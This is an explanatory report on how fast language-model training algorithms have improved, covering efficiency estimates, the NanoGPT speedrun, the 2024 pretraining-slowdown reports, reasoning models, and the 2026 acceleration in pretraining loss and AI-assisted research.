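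There is no useful lower bound on the compute needed to train a language model. Proving one would require an exact statement of the problem and a way to recognise the best answer, but the goal is a low average error on text that people wrote, and no formula describes that text. The irreducible loss limits how low the error can go, but it doesn't set a minimum for the compute needed to get near it. A training method must at least process the text it learns from, but only experiments can show how much text it needs. Researchers therefore must estimate the remaining room for improvement from past progress or by comparison with other systems that learn.

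### How researchers measure past gains

The best-known measurement of past progress is the fit to 231 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho and colleagues started from Hoffmann's scaling law and let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow over time:

L = A/(N × e^(pt))^a + B/(D × e^(qt))^b

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q. If p and q were both 0.5, effective compute would grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, each year. The formula has no floor for the loss because the data were too noisy to estimate one, and including a floor barely changed the result.

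The losses came from published tests on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of news text. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means efficiency grows between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year. The ten best versions together give a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

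Ho and colleagues extrapolated their results to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, although a halving time of 8.4 months gives only about 7,400-fold over nine years. They warned that they had not observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Developers had introduced better methods and larger models at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list two newer estimates, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, for the whole development process, including the stages after pretraining.

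### Savings that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main kind of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so a forecaster who multiplies published gains will overestimate the total.

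Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token raise the total to about 76. That leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold. To explain it, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results to the typical large runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold saving from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Hoffmann's recipe added a factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, which multiply to a total saving of about 3,400-fold.

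A saving of this kind can grow without any new ideas. If the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −α with the old method and −β with the new one, the saving grows as compute to the power β/α − 1. If β is 20% larger than α, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains ever larger models of one modern design. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

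Gundlach's total implies a gain of 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. If compute stops growing and only the other 12% continues, the yearly gain falls to 2.1^0.12, or about 1.09-fold.

| Assumption, with training compute held constant | Gain per year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency keeps improving at the rate Ho and colleagues measured | 2.7 | about 140 |
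| Only the scale-independent gains continue | 1.09 | 1.6 |

The lower row is probably too pessimistic, because researchers may find another advance as large as the transformer. A developer with a 2023 budget who switched from an LSTM to a transformer would have gained the full factor of 352 without any more compute. But there was only one such switch in 11 years, which is too few to predict when the next will come.

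The size of the scale effect is also uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 are a long extrapolation. Researchers have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, and better settings could narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain even when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25%.

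### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, documents algorithmic progress in unusual detail. Contestants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. They may change the model's design, the training method and the software. Training took about 45 minutes in May 2024 and less than a minute and a half by April 2026, after 82 records.

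In 2026, METR estimated how much work these records took. It interviewed two of the most active contributors, who remembered spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. It also had an AI model estimate the hours for every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the contributors' six records, so METR scaled the estimates up, which gave about 16 hours per 1%.

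| Period | Speedup | Labour cost per 1% gain |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | about 14-fold | about $200 |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | about 2.3-fold | about $2,500 (16 hours) |

Returns clearly fell between the two periods. The early contributors mostly brought in techniques that other researchers had already developed, and METR did not count the work of developing them. A separate study from April, listed in METR's *Notes* (2026), classified the contributions and found that later ones were increasingly original.

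Within the second period, however, the work needed for a 1% gain stayed roughly constant while training time more than halved. One contributor explained that good ideas were getting harder to find, but experience and better tools made up for it. At 16 hours per 1%, halving the time again would take about 1,100 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. Progress thus slowed sharply and then held steady, with no sign of a plateau by April 2026. The evidence for constant returns is fairly weak, because the hours are rough and a single halving is too short a range to measure a trend well.

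AI companies' own research seems to show more steeply diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and computing used to produce it. In the simplest model that fits these figures, a constant research effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. If effort stopped growing, efficiency would rise about 6.5-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold if effort kept tripling every year.

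It is unclear how far the speedrun's results apply to large models. The contest produced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers of much larger models have since adopted. But *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, reports that many changes that improve tiny models do not improve big ones. Magic therefore tests each change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps it only if the trend suggests it will help at full scale.

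With this method, Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less training compute. The reduction ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 120-fold on computer science papers. Some of the gain came from Magic's choice of training data, which favoured code and AI research over subjects such as local news. Even so, the result shows that published training methods in 2026 were far from any limit. It is weaker evidence about the best closed models, whose developers may already use similar improvements.

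The speedrun also complicates Gundlach's conclusion that small models have gained little. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a total of 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is close to Ho's rate, even though the model is small. Part of the difference is that the speedrun measures time, which also falls when software keeps the chips busier, while Gundlach's group counted only arithmetic operations.

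### Estimates of the remaining room

The human brain is one benchmark for how efficient learning can become. Published estimates of its computation range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which over 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) adds up to about 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares these totals with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. The last column assumes that efficiency keeps growing 2.7-fold a year.

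| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Room below Grok 4's compute | Years to reach brain level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000-fold | 11 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500-fold | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5-fold | 2 |

This calculation treats Grok 4 as equal to an educated adult. If a system with all of a person's abilities would take 100 times as much compute to train with today's methods, algorithms have 100 times as much room to improve, and every date is almost five years later.

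In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model how far AI could improve through better software alone. They use the brain as a reference point and add an allowance for algorithms more efficient than it. To estimate this allowance, Davidson asked people how training could surpass the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the answers. A reviewer pointed out that there might be further fundamental improvements, so Davidson added an allowance for those too.

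Critics objected that the model's range for this limit was too narrow. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger, and called the allowance for other possible improvements "especially ungrounded". He did not consider this a flaw in the model, because nobody knows how far away the limit is. That defence is fair, but it also means that the model's ceiling cannot be used to forecast when algorithmic progress will stop.

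The comparison with the brain has other weaknesses. Evolution shaped the brain before birth, so a count that starts at birth leaves out part of the training. A learning method that suits neurons may also run poorly on chips built for matrix multiplication. And a language model learns far more facts than any person, so some of its additional compute goes toward broader knowledge. The brain shows that much more efficient learning from limited experience is possible, but not that engineers can reproduce it on current chips.

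### Whether experiments limit progress

Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train the final model. If they cannot replace experiments with more careful thought, a plateau in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, even if AI systems supplied almost unlimited research labour. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives an early version of this argument, suggesting that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms and that better hardware lets researchers try more of them.

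Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute. They combined research compute K and labour L into one measure of research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays constant. If σ is 2.58, research effort grows about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, however much more labour is added.

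To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how much research compute each company used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted strongly towards compute, which gave a σ of 2.58. A value that high implies that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

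They then considered that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. This version replaces a company's total research compute with the number of experiments it can afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies did not replace them with labour. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional labour is useless without more experiments.

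The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This fixes in advance the number of large experiments, which is the input the second version is supposed to measure. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Their review, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

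The speedrun is some evidence that labour can replace compute. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". But the speedrun is a favourable case because each test takes only a few minutes. Magic's method is better evidence, because the company used smaller models to select changes that worked in a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's use of compute also supports this view. In the six months to July 2026, the share of its research compute that went to AI coding agents grew 100-fold, so the company evidently thought it was worth using compute for more labour that could have gone to other research.

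Scale-dependence is the best argument on the other side. Small experiments may lead researchers to reject an algorithm that helps only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale, so researchers would need large experiments to discover them. Models of AI-driven research often leave this problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, covers only the replacement of human research labour by AI, and notes that it cannot show when a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress.

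AI companies could settle much of the dispute with their own data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, a plateau in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress as well.

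## What frontier models did after the slowdown reports of 2024

A shortage of compute, text or good ideas should eventually slow the improvement of new models. In late 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller improvements than before. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published two years later largely confirm this for OpenAI, whose pretraining loss barely moved from early 2023 to late 2025. The models' abilities kept improving because developers trained them to reason and let them use more compute per question. In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again, faster than before.

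### The reports and their evidence

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also disappointed their developers. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference that December he said the reason was that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that there was no wall.

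The public evidence was thin. Journalists relied mostly on unnamed employees, and no company published its models' losses. Many articles also confused the claim that loss was no longer falling at the rate scaling laws predict with the claim that it was still falling but that this no longer made the models much more useful.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo wrote that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that the major companies were turning to other methods, such as reasoning at the time of use. He was concerned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI.

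OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, so the story about it can now be checked. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, responded to OpenAI's loss record by publishing Anthropic's own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) weighs how well loss tracks a model's abilities. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

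| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.03 lower than GPT-4's, a smaller drop than the 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so The Information correctly reported a smaller improvement. But "plateau" overstated the slowdown even in pretraining, since the loss still fell and GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o.

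A forecaster with these figures in early 2025 could still have wrongly taken the small improvement as a sign that the floor was near. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss under Hoffmann's scaling law. If the drop of 0.034 was that 30%, GPT-4 had about 0.11 of reducible loss left, which puts the floor at about 0.80. OpenAI's models went below that level in 2026.

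### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, two months before the slowdown reports. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It can use more compute on a hard question by writing more steps.

This was a design shift because it dropped the assumption that a better model needs a better pretrained base. OpenAI says GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, which led the company to train for it directly. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of this training, because OpenAI calculates it on the base model, which has to predict each token of a fixed text without reasoning first.

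The table shows that models with similar loss can have quite different scores. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models and the second-lowest score. Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, with hardly any difference in loss.

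METR's task-length estimates also rose while OpenAI's loss was flat. Lee lists these values, from which the doubling times follow:

| Model | Release | Task length | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

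The last row is the least certain because METR's range for Opus 4.6 goes as low as 5 hours. If 5 hours is right, task length took about eight months to double in that step, which is not an acceleration. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 is much harder to attribute to measurement uncertainty, and it happened while OpenAI's loss fell by less than 0.01.

Some analysts suspected that the gains would not last because they depended on using ever more compute per task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this view. The discussion of it includes a test of whether the trend is affordable. If task length and the cost of running the model both double every four months, the cost per hour of human work stays the same, and the trend is affordable. If the cost doubles every two months while task length still doubles every four, the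 model gets twice as expensive relative to a person every four months, and buyers will eventually stop paying.

### The fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the losses of 13 models. The loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then changed little for almost three years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Later models had losses below 0.8.

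Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast of training compute was close, co-wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fits two connected straight lines to pretraining losses by release date. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line and by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast, on the second, which begins in February 2026. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

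Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the remaining loss above the floor. Suppose the loss starts at 0.90, the floor is 0.5, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. With Hoffmann's exponents, the loss falls by 0.12 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.06 in the third. The measured rate for 2026 is somewhat above 0.12, and the rate for 2022 to 2025 is far below 0.06. Nobody knows the right floor or exponents for OpenAI's code, and smaller exponents would change these results. Still, the calculation suggests that the years before 2026 were at least as unusual as 2026.

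The fall was also uneven over the years averaged. Most of it came in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took a year at most. The pace in 2026 is no more than about twice the pace of that step.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved its technical problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of spare compute to use. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. The post does not claim that this account is certainly true, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

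OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If this is right, part of the fall was catching up, and the rate of 0.156 a year is a poor guide to 2027. Pachocki still thinks AI could bring many new pretraining methods as early as 2027.

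### Doubts about the loss record

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small. A small set makes each loss a less accurate estimate for code in general. The small size matters less for comparing models, because they all predict the same text and an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all.

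OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. Longer tokens contain more text and are harder to predict. If the new tokens are 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 with the old tokens, and the published losses would understate its improvement over GPT-4. Correcting for this would shrink the contrast between the two periods, but it could not explain why the loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 or why it fell in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

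With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. At least one other developer has therefore reached a loss well below GPT-4.5's. Comparing more companies would require a shared test set and a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as bits per byte.

As models approach the unknown floor of the loss curve, the loss must fall more slowly, although Pachocki expects each small reduction to bring a larger gain in ability. A future flattening of the curve would therefore not by itself show that progress had stopped, just as the flat stretch before 2026 did not.

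### Tests for an acceleration in ability

Because the loss does not measure reasoning, researchers have also checked test results for changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures, mostly with data from 2023 onward.

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Accelerated |
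| METR's task length (logarithm) | Software tasks | Accelerated |
| Mathematics index | Several sets of competition and research-level problems | Accelerated |
| WeirdML V2 index | Programming with five attempts and no outside tools | Steady |

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers judged each curve by hindcasting. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to results up to June 2024, measured the errors over the next six months, added one more result, and repeated the process until the data ran out. They also checked whether dropping single results changed the curves' ranking.

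On the three measures where progress accelerated, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves forecast almost as well on each measure, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than of how fast it is now.

The comparison was also easier in 2026 than it would have been in 2024, because the researchers knew that reasoning models had mattered and could use that to draw the dividing line. A forecaster in early 2024 had no results from such models to fit. Epoch AI adds that several changes came at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more compute at the time of use, and that its data can't separate their effects.

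The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at its restricted conditions. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, one would expect this pattern, and abilities that are harder to check may have improved more slowly. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

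The date of the change is also uncertain. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster ECI trend to early 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. If that is right, the index was already rising faster when the slowdown reports appeared. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

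### METR's study of Anthropic

METR looked for a further acceleration at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It had access to internal test scores and training data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

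One published finding is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human help.) Drawing also on unpublished evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

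METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Compute may still have grown, but not faster than before. Kaplan's figures fit this. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of Grok 4's total. Better algorithms, data and reinforcement learning therefore probably account for much of the improvement in Anthropic's best models.

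METR thinks most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. If the employees are right, most of their extra productivity has not yet sped up the company's progress, perhaps because other parts of the work hold it back.

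Infobae also reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the acceleration because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The second possibility also makes the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss hard to interpret, because both comparisons measure 2026 against a period that includes the slowdown people reported in 2024.

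METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible limits changed several times during the study. Readers cannot examine the reasoning because it is among the parts Anthropic redacted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

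### The case against an acceleration

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that scaling alone will produce general intelligence, objected in May 2026 to the alarm over METR's task-length results for Claude Mythos. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos lies fairly close to the existing trend on the ECI, a broader measure than task length, which covers only software. On this reading, METR's graph showed unusual progress in software, while AI in general was improving about as fast as before.

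Marcus also points out that METR's headline figure requires success in only half of attempts. A model that completes a 16-hour task half the time is of limited use to someone who cannot easily tell which attempts succeeded. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined and self-contained, while real work often depends on other people, has changing goals, and leaves room for disagreement about whether the result is good. Models could therefore improve quickly on benchmarks but much more slowly at real work.

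These are good reasons not to read task length as a measure of general ability, but they are weaker evidence that progress has not accelerated. Requiring 80% success lowers the whole curve, but acceleration depends on whether the curve gets steeper. And a model on the 2026 ECI trend is following one that was already faster than the trend before 2024.

Naam's graph could not include the unreleased models that much of METR's later finding depends on. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, a smaller acceleration than METR's, also fits the data well. With so few models since the change, it is hard to tell a jump from a steeper slope,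 and a forecaster who mistakes the first for the second will expect too much progress over the next few years.

### How the late-2024 forecasts fared

The reports of 2024 described OpenAI's results fairly accurately. A very large and expensive run had brought a modest improvement, and its models' loss then stayed near GPT-4's level for another year. Sutskever's explanation, a shortage of text, fits the later results less well. If that had been the main obstacle, the loss should not have fallen so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI had found substitutes for new text by then. OpenAI says its investments in research and compute were slow to produce results, which suggests that it had reached the limit of a particular way of training.

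Many readers drew the broader conclusion that AI progress as a whole was about to level off, which neither Sutskever nor Caputo had said. That conclusion proved wrong within months. Readers could have avoided the mistake, because reasoning models were already on sale, so anyone reading about Orion in November 2024 could try o1-preview. By contrast, forecasters of the lithography limits in the 1970s could hardly have known about lenses that nobody had designed.

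The shift to reasoning when pretraining slowed resembles the earlier shift to multicore chips. When clock rates stalled, manufacturers added cores, and total performance kept rising. In both cases, a plateau in one component was a poor guide to the whole system's progress. The gains were also uneven. Extra cores did little for programs that run mostly in sequence, and reinforcement learning seems to have helped most where a computer can check the answer.

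Pretraining loss and processor clock rates stalled for different reasons. Heat stopped clock rates from rising, and twenty years later they are only slightly higher. Nobody has identified a comparable physical obstacle to lowering pretraining loss, which started falling again after about three years. Pretraining loss has behaved more like the technologies Sood and colleagues studied, whose performance often stayed flat for years and then improved sharply.

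One successful shift does not make the next one likely. Multicore chips brought diminishing returns for ordinary programs within about ten years, as Amdahl's law implied. Training on reasoning may also reach a limit, and two years of results are not enough to show where that limit is.
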